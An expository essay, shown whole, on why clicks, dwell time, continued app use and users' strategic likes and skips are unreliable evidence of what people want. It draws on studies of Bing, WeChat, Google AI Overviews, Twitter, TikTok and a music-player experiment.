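An engineer who wants to know whether the clicked page was any good can check how long the user stayed. A common cut-off is 30 seconds. *Struggling or Exploring?* (Hassan, White and colleagues, 2014), an analysis of Bing searches, counts a click as successful if the visit lasts longer than that, and as a quick retreat if it lasts less than 15 seconds.

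Someone who spends three minutes on a page may be enjoying it, hunting for one number in a badly organised article, or reading to the end and finding that the answer isn't there. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2010), in *Can search systems detect users' task difficulty?*, found that dwell time on documents helps to detect when people are working on a difficult task. One system could therefore treat the same three minutes as a sign of satisfaction while another treats them as a sign of difficulty.

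Kelly and Belkin, in *Display Time as Implicit Feedback* (2004), tested how well display time predicts a page's usefulness in everyday life. They gave seven doctoral students laptops with logging software and followed them for 14 weeks. Each week the students assigned the pages they had viewed to their own tasks, such as writing a dissertation, shopping or reading the news, and rated each page's usefulness on a seven-point scale. They rated 4,845 pages in total.

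Only one of the seven students spent significantly different amounts of time on pages they rated differently. Viewing time depended more on the task, varying significantly between tasks for five of the seven. One student kept news pages open significantly longer than shopping pages. One student also consistently stayed on pages longer than the rest, and another consistently left sooner. Counting views longer than 30 seconds as successes would give both the slow reader and anyone reading the news many apparent successes.

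Seven people are too few to show that viewing time is useless in general, and Kelly and Belkin do not claim that their sample was representative. They also had trouble measuring viewing time reliably. The laptop software sometimes failed, so they tried to fill the gaps with times from a proxy server, a computer that relayed the students' page requests. For the 2,776 pages with both measurements, the two sets of times were practically unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01, so they discarded the server times. A company that sees only page requests may have the same problem and no second measurement to detect it with.

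Companies have nonetheless used dwell time on a large scale. *Reweighting Clicks with Dwell Time in Recommendation* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2023) describes how the Chinese app WeChat used it to train its article recommender, Top Stories, aiming to stop the system from learning from clicks on misleading headlines. A click normally counted as a "valid read" only if the user stayed for at least 15 seconds, which excluded about 19% of clicks. The engineers made exceptions for people who rarely click and for items that most readers finish quickly, but ignored all visits shorter than five seconds.

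They then gave each valid read a weight that depends on its length in seconds, T:

weight = 2.319 / (1 + exp(−(T − 15) / 20)) − 0.744

A visit of 15 seconds gets a weight of about 0.42, one minute gets 1.35 and ten minutes gets 1.58. The weight rises fastest at 15 seconds, where the engineers wanted the system to distinguish a real read from a mistaken click. It barely rises after 200 seconds, so that the system doesn't favour long articles and heavy users. In a seven-day test on nearly five million users, the share of recommended items that people clicked rose by 2.6%, while total dwell time fell, as the engineers had expected. The method had been in use for more than four months when they published.

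This approach should filter out many false positives caused by misleading headlines, because people who feel tricked tend to leave quickly. But the engineers set the 15-second limit at one standard deviation below the average visit length on a logarithmic scale, without asking readers which visits had been worthwhile. They treat a given amount of time as an equally strong positive signal from everyone, reasoning that everyone gives up the same amount by spending it. But a reader can also spend three minutes discovering that an article is useless. The test measured clicks, time and the number of items shown, so it doesn't show whether people were more satisfied or were choosing the least dull article in a dull feed.

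### Struggling and exploring

A single visit is hard to interpret, but the steps before and after it may help explain it. For example, two people might each enter several queries on one subject and open several pages. One is planning a career change and enjoys finding out about different jobs. The other wants to know whether last year's tax software will still work and can't find the answer. Hassan and colleagues called the first kind of session exploring and the second struggling, and tried to tell them apart automatically.

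Paid judges looked at the queries, clicks and times in 3,000 search sessions from four weeks of Bing logs in March 2013, each with at least three different queries on a related subject. They labelled 40% as exploring, 23% as exploring with some struggle and 36% as struggling, and couldn't judge the remaining 1%. Fewer than half of the struggling sessions ended in full success, compared with more than three quarters of the purely exploring ones.

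Counting queries doesn't separate the two groups. Exploring sessions averaged 4.50 different queries and struggling sessions 4.36, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Struggling users also clicked on many results, perhaps because the links looked more promising than the pages turned out to be. In the researchers' tax example, the user opened five pages in about half an hour. A learner that treats each click as a sign of preference would wrongly conclude that this frustrated user liked all five.

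The wording of the queries is more revealing. People who struggle keep returning to their first query and replace a word here and there, whereas people who explore drop old ideas and add new ones. Explorers also stay longer on the pages they open, although the gap narrows as the session goes on. Struggling users spend much of their time on pages after their last query, when many of them finally find what they need. People more often struggle when they search for software and downloads, and more often explore when they search for travel and clothes.

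Hassan and colleagues trained a classifier on five groups of features: the queries, the changes between queries, the clicks and dwell times, the past behaviour of other people who entered the same queries, and the subjects of the pages. With the whole session available, it matched the judges' labels 81.7% of the time, compared with 64% for always guessing "exploring". With only the text, subject and history of the first query, it matched them 73.6% of the time, and adding behaviour up to the third query raised this to 80.4%. By the end of the session, the changes between queries were the most useful features.

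Knowing the type of session also made success easier to predict. A standard model based on the sequence of queries and clicks predicted the judges' verdict on success 70.8% of the time. Adding the classifier's prediction of session type raised this to 74.1%, and adding the judges' own label raised it to 76.8%.

The main weakness is that outside judges supplied the labels. They inferred what searchers were experiencing from much the same log that the classifier used, so the classifier may have learned how observers interpret behaviour and not how the searchers felt. Hassan and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest asking searchers at the time. Success is also a limited measure of whether people got what they wanted. *Struggling and Success in Web Search* (Odijk, White and colleagues, 2015) points out that a struggle leaves people frustrated and dissatisfied even when they eventually find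 the answer. A learner given only the long visit at the end would record a success and miss the half hour of bad options before it.

### Learning from a driver's route

Road navigation raises the same problem, because drivers can only take roads that are open. Suppose a driver dislikes motorways and would accept up to ten extra minutes to avoid one. Her drive to work takes 20 minutes by motorway and 25 by a back road, so she normally takes the back road. Then roadworks close a bridge on the back road, and the only other route that avoids the motorway takes 40 minutes, so she takes the motorway every day until the bridge reopens.

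A navigation app with an outdated map would infer that she won't spend even five extra minutes to avoid the motorway. This is false, and after the bridge reopens the app will recommend the motorway even though she dislikes it. An app that knows about the closure would infer only that she won't spend 20 extra minutes, which is true. This conclusion is less precise, but it is consistent with the correct value of ten minutes.

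Route data give a much fuller picture of the available options than search data do, because a digital map lists nearly every road, while search results may leave out the ideal page. But the map may omit a closure, and it doesn't show which roads the driver has never heard of or which tolls she can't afford. It also covers only driving. If she has no station nearby, even a complete record of her journeys will show only which roads she prefers, and not that she would rather take a train.

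### When no click means success

The errors so far have mostly been false positives, in which people act on something they didn't really want. Search engines also produce false negatives. Someone who looks up the weather and sees the forecast at the top of the results has no reason to click, yet engineers have generally treated a search without a click as a failure. Li, Huffman and Tokuda, in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* (2009), call this good abandonment, meaning that the results page satisfied the person with no need to click or try another query. They found that potentially good abandonments made up a significant share of all searches without clicks, and that the rate was higher on phones than on PCs. Good abandonment is a problem for most measures of satisfaction because they rely on clicks and dwell time (Williams, Kiselava and colleagues, *Detecting Good Abandonment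 in Mobile Search*, 2016).

The problem has grown since 2024, when Google began to place AI-generated answers, called AI Overviews, on many of its results pages. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues analysed the browsing of 900 US adults during March 2025 (*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, 2026). About 18% of their searches produced an AI Overview. People clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits with an overview and 16% without. They clicked on a source cited in the overview only about 1% of the time.

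The overviews may not have caused the difference. Google shows them more often for longer queries and questions, and someone with a simple question may be less inclined to open a page anyway. The difference remained after Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the form of the query and individual habits, but other differences between the searches could still have contributed to it.

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, addressed the question of cause with a randomised experiment. They recruited 1,065 people in the United States to install a browser extension and followed their searches for two weeks in early 2026. For 374 of them, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up. A control group of 396 saw Google as usual. The rest used Google's conversational AI Mode, but so many dropped out that their results are hard to interpret.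 More than 95% of people in the two main groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

| Searches that triggered an AI Overview | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on outside websites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches without such a click | 72% | 54% |

Searches that didn't trigger an overview showed no significant difference between the groups, as one would expect if the overviews were responsible. The two groups made about the same number of searches and gave similar answers when later asked how easy it had been to find information and how good the results were. In a later summary with slightly revised figures, Agarwal and Sen add that people who clicked through to a website were about as likely to leave at once, and stayed about as long, whether or not Google had shown them overviews.

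A learner that rewards clicks would therefore score search with the overviews as much worse, although users reported no change. Many of the lost clicks were probably good abandonments, but the survey can't show that all of them were, because it asked about search as a whole, not individual searches. Gains on some searches could have hidden losses on others, and people can't report a mistake in a summary they never checked. Some users may also have accepted an adequate summary because it was in front of them, when a page further down would have served them better. This accommodation would look the same in the log as a good abandonment.

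As many as 68% of US Google searches in the first four months of 2026 ended without a click through to a publicly available website, according to SparkToro's analysis of Similarweb data, which the UCLA Anderson Review reports. An engineer who counts all of these searches as failures, or all of them as successes, will get a very wrong picture of what users think.

AI Overviews have also made the 30-second rule more ambiguous. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, point out that if someone reads an overview and then spends a long time on another page, the overview may have failed to answer the question, or it may have made them curious to learn more. To find out how much behaviour reveals about satisfaction, they collected 6,589 searches from a commercial search engine that had asked its users to rate the overview from 1 to 5.

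Fixed rules predicted these ratings poorly. On searches set aside for testing, the correlation with the ratings was 0.29 for a rule based on dwell time and 0.18 for a rule based on clicks and repeated queries. Wang and colleagues then trained a language model to consider each action in context before predicting the rating, for example by comparing the overview with the page the user opened next. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.46. Squaring these correlations shows that a straight-line prediction would account for about 8% of the variation in ratings using the dwell-time rule and 21% using the language model.

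## Why people keep using what they would rather not use

People keep using things they would rather use less, or would rather didn't exist. Even daily use of an app can therefore mislead, although it looks like better evidence of approval than a single click because the user has had hundreds of chances to leave. One reason people keep using such an app is impulse. They mean to stop, and could at any moment, but they see the next post and keep going. The other reason is that leaving would mean losing something they aren't willing to give up, such as contact with friends who stay.

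A student who stays on Instagram because the whole class is there has no way to get what they want, which is for the class to be somewhere else. Staying is accommodation in the strict sense. A person who scrolls past midnight could have put the phone down, so the term doesn't strictly apply to them. A reward model given a complete list of each person's options would have the information it needs to infer what the student wants, but it would still misjudge what the person scrolling wants.

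### Two selves and a stream of posts

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away. The platform in their model likewise wants to make its users happy but can observe only what they do.

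The model divides the user into an impulsive self and a considered self, and treats the considered self's wishes as what the person really wants. The user looks at one item after another, and four quantities determine what happens:

- v is the average value of an item to the considered self while it still wants more.
- W is the value of whatever the user would otherwise be doing, which is the outside option.
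- q is the chance, after each item, that the considered self wants another.
- p is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self, in which case the user goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to leave.

A session has two phases. In the first, the considered self still wants more. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net gain of v − W. Then the considered self has had enough and gets nothing from further items, but the user can't leave until an item fails to appeal to impulse. This second phase lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs W, because the user could have been doing something else. Adding the phases gives:

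average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W p/(1 − p)

The considered self also decides whether to open the app at all. It anticipates its own lapses, and the user stays away if the expected net benefit is negative.

Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9. The first phase lasts 10 items and brings a benefit of 5. If p is 0.5, impulse adds one item, so the session lasts 11 items and the benefit falls to 4. If the platform switches to more tempting posts and p rises to 0.8, impulse adds four items, so the session lasts 14 items and the benefit falls to 1. The engineers see sessions grow by 27%, while users lose three quarters of the benefit.

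At p = 0.9 the benefit would be −4, so the user quits. The turning point is p = 5/6, where a session lasts 15 items and the benefit is zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that whenever p is the only thing a platform can change, the value of p that produces the most engagement leaves the user with no benefit. On the platform's charts, engagement climbs steadily until the user suddenly quits "cold turkey".

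Recording more sessions wouldn't help the engineers predict this, because the distribution of session lengths stays the same if p and q are swapped. When v = 4, W = 1, q = 0.8 and p = 0.5, the average session has five wanted items and one unwanted one, for a benefit of 14. With p and q swapped, it has two wanted items and four unwanted ones, for a benefit of 2. Sessions average six items in both cases, and a learner couldn't tell the cases apart even with unlimited data on session lengths.

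### When engagement and benefit rise together

Longer sessions can also mean happier users. If nothing on the platform appeals to impulse and the engineers find posts that are more valuable and stay interesting for longer, engagement and benefit rise together. Tempting posts may also be more enjoyable. The last column of this table shows the case where an item's value rises with its pull on impulse (v = 1.5 + 0.4p), with W and q as before.

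| Chance p that impulse continues | Average session if the user visits | Benefit if v stays at 1.5 | Benefit if v rises with p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 items | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 items | 4 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 14 items | 1 | 4.2 |
| 0.9 | 19 items | −4 (user quits) | −0.4 (user quits) |

When value rises with temptation, the first increase in p helps users and the second harms them, but both make sessions longer. Engineers who checked with users after the first increase and found them happier could easily keep raising p until it did harm.

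Kleinberg and colleagues show that when the most engaging content differs from the content that is best for users, the engaging content must appeal more to impulse, hold the considered self for longer while giving it less value per item, or both. Their example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. Someone who sits through the series because nobody made the short video is accommodating what is available rather than acting on impulse, like the chatbot user who wanted two sentences and settled for four paragraphs.

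Conversely, if no content is very tempting and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement comes close to maximising benefit. Whether a real platform meets these conditions has to be tested with data. The model also assumes that today's scrolling has no effect on tomorrow's, so it leaves out habits.

### How much phone use is unwanted

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) measured self-control and habit in an experiment with about 2,000 American adults. Participants installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

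The researchers gave a randomly chosen group a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and in most cases the user couldn't immediately override it. Someone who always used their phone as much as they had planned would gain nothing from such a tool. 78% of the group set limits that constrained their use and kept them through the final weeks, although nobody paid them to. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to have the tool for three weeks.

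The researchers also offered some participants, chosen separately at random, $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. These participants used the apps 56 minutes a day less, a drop of 39%. After the payments stopped, they still used them 19 minutes a day less for the next three weeks and 12 minutes less for the three weeks after that. Using the apps less made people want them less later, so an impulsive hour today presumably leads to more use next week. A system that treats time spent as preference would then mistake both the impulsive hour and the later use it caused for what people want.

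Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of the time people spend on the six apps, or 48 minutes a day. Only the 22 minutes come directly from the experiment. The rest comes from how habits build up over time in the model, which depends on assumptions such as how quickly a habit fades. The participants had volunteered through Facebook and Instagram adverts at the start of the coronavirus pandemic, and the surveys guided them in setting limits to match their ideal use. Offering the tool without this guidance would probably have had less effect. But adjusting the sample to resemble the US population increased the estimate.

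Self-control problems affect some people's use far more than others'. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy paper on the same experiment, reports that these problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% did not want to change how long they spent on their phones, while about 40% wanted to cut their time by more than a fifth. Correcting for self-control problems by discounting everyone's time by a third would undervalue the time of people who are content with their use and still count as preference much of the time that others regret.

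### Posts that people engage with but don't want

Total time can't show which posts people would rather have missed. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) looked for such posts on Twitter (now X) in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content*. Twitter ranked tweets by how likely each user was to engage with them, for example by replying, retweeting or lingering for at least two minutes.

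In February 2023, 806 Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking had chosen for them, before they could see the tweets. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. They showed participants both sets, mixed in random order, and asked, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Because the recent tweets came from accounts the participants had chosen, the comparison separates the effect of the ranking from the effect of whom people follow.

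Overall, participants rated the tweets the ranking chose slightly higher than recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings vary). But they rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower than recent political tweets. The political tweets it chose expressed far more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. They also left readers feeling worse about those opponents.

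Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site when tweets are ranked by engagement than when they appear in order of time. But when people were asked what they wanted, the engagement ranking did barely better than showing the newest tweets, and on politics it did worse. A reward model trained on this engagement would learn to give high scores to angry political tweets, even for people who say they don't want them.

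Impulse is a likely explanation, since people often can't resist answering a post that annoys them, but the audit didn't test why people engaged. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) mentions that audits using automated accounts are often criticised because a ranking may simply reflect preferences learned from users. The Twitter audit largely avoids this problem, because the people surveyed were the ones whose behaviour had shaped the ranking. *Rabble-Rousers* uses the audit's data to study which accounts gain visibility, so it extends the audit but doesn't independently replicate it.

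The audit has other limits. The participants were online survey workers, who were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they rated some twenty tweets in a row, which is unlike normal Twitter use. The comparison may also understate the ranking's influence. People tend to follow accounts that the ranking has shown them, so it probably also affected which "recent" tweets they saw.

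### No acceptable way out

A person who wants less of an app can set a limit, but one who wants everybody to leave can't bring that about alone. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested how common this wish is among US college students who used TikTok or Instagram. They asked each student to put a price on three versions of a four-week break:

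| Average value to users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone while others stay | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| Leaving after the researchers have asked all other participating students to leave for pay | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| All participating students leave together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

To encourage honest answers, the researchers told the students that their choices could determine what really happened and how much money they received. For the joint break, each student first chose between everyone leaving and everyone staying, with no money involved. Those who wanted everyone to leave then said how much money they would turn down to make that happen. 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were willing to give up money for a joint break.

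The same students who want $55 to leave TikTok would pay $24 for it to disappear from campus, and there is no contradiction in that. Write u(1, X) for the value of using the app when a share X of other students use it, and u(0, X) for the value of not using it while they do. The payment for leaving alone measures the difference between the two:

u(1, X) − u(0, X) = $55

The joint break compares using the app now with a campus where nobody does. If the value of that campus is set at zero, then:

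u(1, X) = −$24, and so u(0, X) = −$24 − $55 = −$79

The average user is $24 worse off than if TikTok didn't exist, but would be $79 worse off as the only person without it. So users stay, and doing so is neither a mistake nor a lapse of self-control. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap.

TikTok use is also a clear case of accommodation. A learner that sees some users leave and others stay would correctly find that the average user values staying on TikTok $55 more than leaving. An engineer would be wrong to conclude from this that TikTok makes the average user $55 better off. Most TikTok users in the sample preferred a campus without TikTok, an option that could never appear in any individual's log.

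A company can give people more reason to stay on its app by making the app better or by making life without it worse. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of Apple's iPhone, which shows messages from Android phones in green bubbles, marking their senders as people without an iPhone. They also suggest that Instagram's disappearing posts may make people afraid of being left out. A system rewarded whenever users return would get the same reward for either kind of change.

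Economists have modelled how such a trap might form. In the model described in UNSW's *How do social media platforms trap users in networks* (2026), influential people join first, and "resistors", who dislike the platform, eventually sign up because the social disadvantages of staying away become too great. The researchers compare this to parties that people don't want to attend but feel they must because others are going.

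Impulse and the trap often affect the same person. Bursztyn and colleagues asked users who would prefer a world without the platform why they still used it, and 76% of those on Instagram and 40% of those on TikTok mentioned fear of missing out. Addiction or poor self-control came up in 11% of the Instagram answers and 33% of the TikTok ones (people could give more than one reason). The two may also reinforce each other. Allcott and colleagues point out that if one person's excessive use makes a platform more attractive to others, and staying away less attractive, those others will use it more too, and habit will then increase their use further.

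### How far to trust the trap

The joint break never took place, because the researchers had promised to carry it out at a university only if they recruited more than two thirds of its students, and they didn't reach that share anywhere. Students in the Instagram survey put the chance of success at about 45% on average, so most of them probably took the question seriously. Those who thought success more likely were at least as negative about the platform as the others.

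Selection is a bigger problem, because only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users agreed to take part, and people who like an app may be less willing to join a study about giving it up. Among Instagram users who agreed, 57% said they would prefer to live in a world without the platform. Even among those who refused, 39% said the same.

The share of users who seem trapped also depends on the question asked. Although 60% of TikTok users would pay for a joint break, only 33% said they would prefer a world without TikTok. Among Instagram users, 46% would pay for a joint break, but 57% would prefer a world without Instagram. The figures needn't match, because a month's break on one campus is very different from abolishing an app everywhere, but they leave the share of trapped users uncertain even within this sample.

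A check with navigation apps such as Google Maps suggests that the questions themselves didn't create the result. The researchers asked users of these apps nearly the same questions, although being the only person without a navigation app has few social consequences. These users also valued a joint break differently from leaving alone, but on average they still wanted to be paid for the joint break. If the negative values for TikTok and Instagram came only from a dislike of technology companies or confusion about the procedure, users of navigation apps should have given negative values too.

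Students who don't use a platform may also lose from it. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that TikTok users would pay $24 on average for a campus without TikTok. The average rises to $43 when non-users are included. Data from TikTok's users alone would miss the non-users' losses.

### What can be said for revealed preference

Continued use is still some evidence of what people want. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, a person who keeps coming back must expect to gain from each visit, because the considered self decides whether to return and takes into account the impulse that will follow. Real people are not quite so far-sighted, but participants in the phone experiment who received neither the tool nor the payments underestimated their future use by only about 4%. With an error that small, a decision to open an app is some guide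 to what a person wants, at least if they aren't in a trap and didn't arrive by following a link from a friend.

People can also use something too much and still gain from it overall. Allcott and colleagues estimate the loss from self-control problems at about $4.62 per person over three weeks, or $20.3 billion a year across all American social media users. They compare this with estimates that individual platforms are worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to their American users. But Bursztyn and colleagues observe that earlier estimates of what social media is worth to people either hold everyone else's use fixed or assume that non-users lose nothing, so they could count the fear of being left out as a benefit.

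Even if a third of use is unwanted, cutting down may improve well-being only modestly. Participants whom Allcott and colleagues paid to cut down reported an improvement of 0.09 standard deviations. It came mainly from better concentration and less distraction, with no significant change in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. The experiment lasted only weeks, so it can't rule out larger effects over years.

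People can also be wrong about their own overuse. Research by Anderson and Wood suggests that Instagram users overestimate how addicted they are, perhaps partly because of news coverage (Nature Asia, 2025). According to NDTV's *New study shows most Instagram use is habit not addiction*, 18% of participants said they felt somewhat addicted and another 5% substantially so, but only 2% showed symptoms that pointed to a risk of addiction. In a second sample of 824 users, those asked to think of their scrolling as an addiction felt less in control and blamed themselves more than those who heard it called a habit. Asking people about their "addiction" in a survey may therefore cause some of the regret they report.

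This finding weakens the evidence from questionnaires more than the evidence from time limits. Anderson and Wood looked for signs of a clinical problem, and a person can waste an hour a day on their phone without having one. The people who set limits in the phone experiment also went beyond expressing regret by accepting a real restriction and keeping it for weeks, although the researchers encouraged them to aim for an ideal screen time, which may have influenced the limits they chose.

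What people say they want can have faults of its own. Milli and colleagues sorted each participant's tweets again, this time by whether the participant had asked for more like them. The new top ten contained less anger and hostility than Twitter's ranking, but nearly all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, and tweets from political opponents became rarer. A platform that followed these answers exactly might give people more of what they ask for and less contact with anyone who disagrees with them. (The participants could choose from only about twenty tweets, and might have welcomed civil posts from opponents if there had been more of them.)

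What people do, as well as what they say, can reveal preferences that ordinary use conceals. Examples include setting a time limit and turning down money to get a campus without TikTok. These choices revealed such preferences because the researchers added an option that the apps don't normally provide. Allcott and colleagues suggest a similar test for individual features such as autoplay. By this test, a feature is addictive if people choosing in advance would rather not have it, and engaging if it makes them want to allow themselves more time. Both kinds lengthen sessions, so an engineer needs something besides session length to tell them apart, such as surveys, return visits or a switch that lets people turn the feature off.

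## Users who act to steer the algorithm

People often use likes, skips and pauses to change what an app shows them, but the company records these same actions as signs of preference. Someone might ignore a song they enjoy to avoid getting too many similar ones, or like a dull post to see more from its author. This strategic behaviour can mislead a reward model even if the model has data on every option the person had and the person has perfect self-control.

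### Planning for later recommendations

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, define strategic behaviour by contrasting two kinds of user. At each step t, an algorithm recommends an item Z_t, the user responds with some behaviour B_t, and the user gets a benefit U(Z_t, B_t). The two users choose their responses differently:

naive user: choose the B_t that maximises U(Z_t, B_t)

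strategic user: choose responses that maximise the expected value of U(Z_1, B_1) + … + U(Z_T, B_T)

The strategic user's sum depends on which items come later, and therefore on the user's beliefs about the algorithm, which may be wrong. If there is only one round (T = 1), the two users behave identically.

Suppose hearing a certain song is worth 1 to a listener and skipping it is worth 0. She believes that if she hears it out, every later song will be in the same style and worth 0.5 to her, but if she skips it, the mix will stay varied and each later song will be worth 0.7. A naive listener hears the song out, while a strategic one gives up 1 now to gain 0.2 on each later song, so she skips it if she expects to hear more than five others. The log then records a skip for a song she likes.

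A naive user's behaviour doesn't depend on how the algorithm works or how many rounds are left. If people behave differently when only their beliefs about these things change, they are not naive in this sense.

### The music-player experiment

Cen and colleagues tested this with a music player they built. They recruited 750 people online and analysed data from 657, after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually. The player chose songs at random from chart hits in 16 genres, whatever the listener did, so differences in behaviour couldn't come from differences in the recommendations.

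The researchers told half the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the musical tastes of the general population. Everyone then had two five-minute listening sessions. In the first, participants used the player as they would use Spotify or Pandora. Before the second, the researchers told one randomly chosen group that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another that it would give more weight to dwell time. A third group got no such information.

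In the second session, the group that had heard about likes and dislikes used them on 11.7 songs on average, about 1.8 times as many as the 6.4 in the group that had heard about dwell time (the paper's abstract gives 1.9). The group with no information fell in between. People who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than those who didn't, skipped three more songs within five seconds, and spent less time on each song. They seem to have given up some listening pleasure to give the algorithm more information.

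Participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted, but Cen and colleagues give three reasons why this can't explain all the results. First, each person heard only one account of the study's purpose, and the promise of recommendations changed behaviour on every measure even though it gave no hint about which buttons to press. Second, the group told about dwell time also gave fewer likes and dislikes, although its instructions didn't mention them. Third, people under 35 responded to the promise mainly with quick skips, while older people used the other controls more.

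The first reason is the most convincing. The third is weak, because younger and older people might also try to please a researcher in different ways. If participants were acting strategically, information about the algorithm should also have mattered most to those who expected recommendations from it, but it had about the same effect on both halves of the sample. Cen and colleagues suggest that participants brought habits from real music services. That could explain the similar effect, but so could some willingness to follow instructions.

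The averages show that people press the like button more when they think it counts, but they don't show that people press it for songs they dislike. Some participants did report doing so. One hated a song by the punk band Blink-182 but pressed like anyway, to get more punk.

After the experiment, the researchers asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to their algorithms or "hide" things from them in ordinary life. ChatGPT classified about 47% of the answers as clearly strategic, 28% as not strategic and 25% as unclear. These shares are rough because they are averages of ten runs that differed considerably, and because the question included examples of strategic behaviour, which may have prompted people to agree.

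### How people steer their feeds

*Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) surveyed 100 American TikTok users and found a similar share, with around 60% saying they acted to influence their future feeds. Almost 30% said they would watch a wider range of videos if TikTok had a private mode that recorded nothing. Some of them already avoided videos they liked because they didn't want them to "clog" the feed. The participants were older than typical TikTok users, so the share among all users may be different.

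Li and colleagues interviewed 34 people, mostly young users of the Chinese apps Douyin and Xiaohongshu, to study how people steer the algorithm. They found deliberate use of ordinary actions to be so common that they named it "intentional implicit feedback". To influence the algorithm, 20 participants ignored or swiped past posts, 19 started new searches and 14 clicked on posts. Twelve stopped using an app for a while or switched to another. One of them had watched a couple of videos about OpenAI and found his feed full of AI, so he stayed away until the AI content became less frequent. A learner could easily mistake such a break for a loss of interest in the app.

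Participants chose their method according to their aim. When they wanted more variety, they used ordinary actions in 24 of the 29 instances that Li and colleagues counted, and explicit feedback in the other five. To get rid of offensive or low-quality posts, they used explicit feedback, such as the "Not interested" button, in 10 of 12 instances. One woman swiped past posts instead of using the button because she thought that if many people pressed it, a post might not reach those who needed it.

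Most implicit feedback was not strategic, even in these interviews. Participants did not intend to influence the algorithm in 105 of the 163 instances they described. These figures are for what people mentioned, not how often they did it. Many of the deliberate signals were accurate, since people often swiped past posts that bored them. But in a log, these swipes look the same as those of Ariela, the student who skips videos she enjoys.

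### Why the log doesn't predict the next algorithm

Strategic behaviour can make a recommender work better while making its data less reliable. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, give the example of a film service that recognises only three types of user: those who click on horror, those who click on comedy, and those who click on anything. One user likes four in five horror films and one in five comedies. If she clicks on every film she likes, the service decides that she clicks on anything and shows her equal numbers of each, so she likes half of what she sees:

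½ × 4/5 + ½ × 1/5 = 1/2

If a viewer ignores the comedies she likes, the service classifies her as a horror fan. It then shows her almost nothing but horror, and she likes about four in five of the films it shows. The company also gains, because she clicks more often.

Suppose the company considers launching a channel that shows only comedies. She would click on one film in five there, because her tastes would be the same and she would no longer have a reason to hide them. From its log, the company would wrongly predict that she would never click on anything. It would have predicted her behaviour correctly from a log of naive clicks.

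Cen, Ilyas and Mądry prove that such errors can be almost as large as the range of possible outcomes allows. This can happen even when the new algorithm barely differs from the old one and the company's model can represent nearly any behaviour. But when users are naive, a sufficiently detailed model can predict the results of a new algorithm as accurately as the company likes, provided the algorithm treats similar users similarly. The first result is a worst case, so it doesn't show how large the errors usually are.

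A more detailed model can make matters worse when users are strategic. The horror fan gets the films she wants because the company misreads her clicks. If the company adds a user type that fits her clicks better but comes with a worse feed, she may have to distort her behaviour further to get those films.

Developers use a reward model's scores to train a new system, so the model normally has to predict how people will behave under a different algorithm. If people skipped things to correct a fault in the old system, the new one may learn to avoid those things even after the fault is gone. Tests of a new system can also mislead. People may press "like" more often because they enjoy the new recommendations, or because the recommendations are poor and they are trying to improve them.

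### Why minority tastes may bear the cost

The horror fan gains from her strategy, but when many people with unusual tastes do the same, they can all end up worse off. In Haupt and colleagues' model, a platform shows each new user a random mix of videos for a trial period and then settles on one kind to recommend. It assumes that what people watch reflects what they like. The majority likes majority and mainstream videos, while the minority likes niche and mainstream ones.

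Suppose 45% of users belong to the minority, and they like 90% of niche videos and 90% of mainstream ones. The trial is so short that a minority user who watches everything she likes will watch an average of only 0.3 videos of each kind. Watching a video she likes is worth 1 to her, and getting niche recommendations afterwards is worth 1.8 in total. If other minority users skip mainstream videos, the platform will classify anyone who watches a mainstream video and no niche one as part of the majority.

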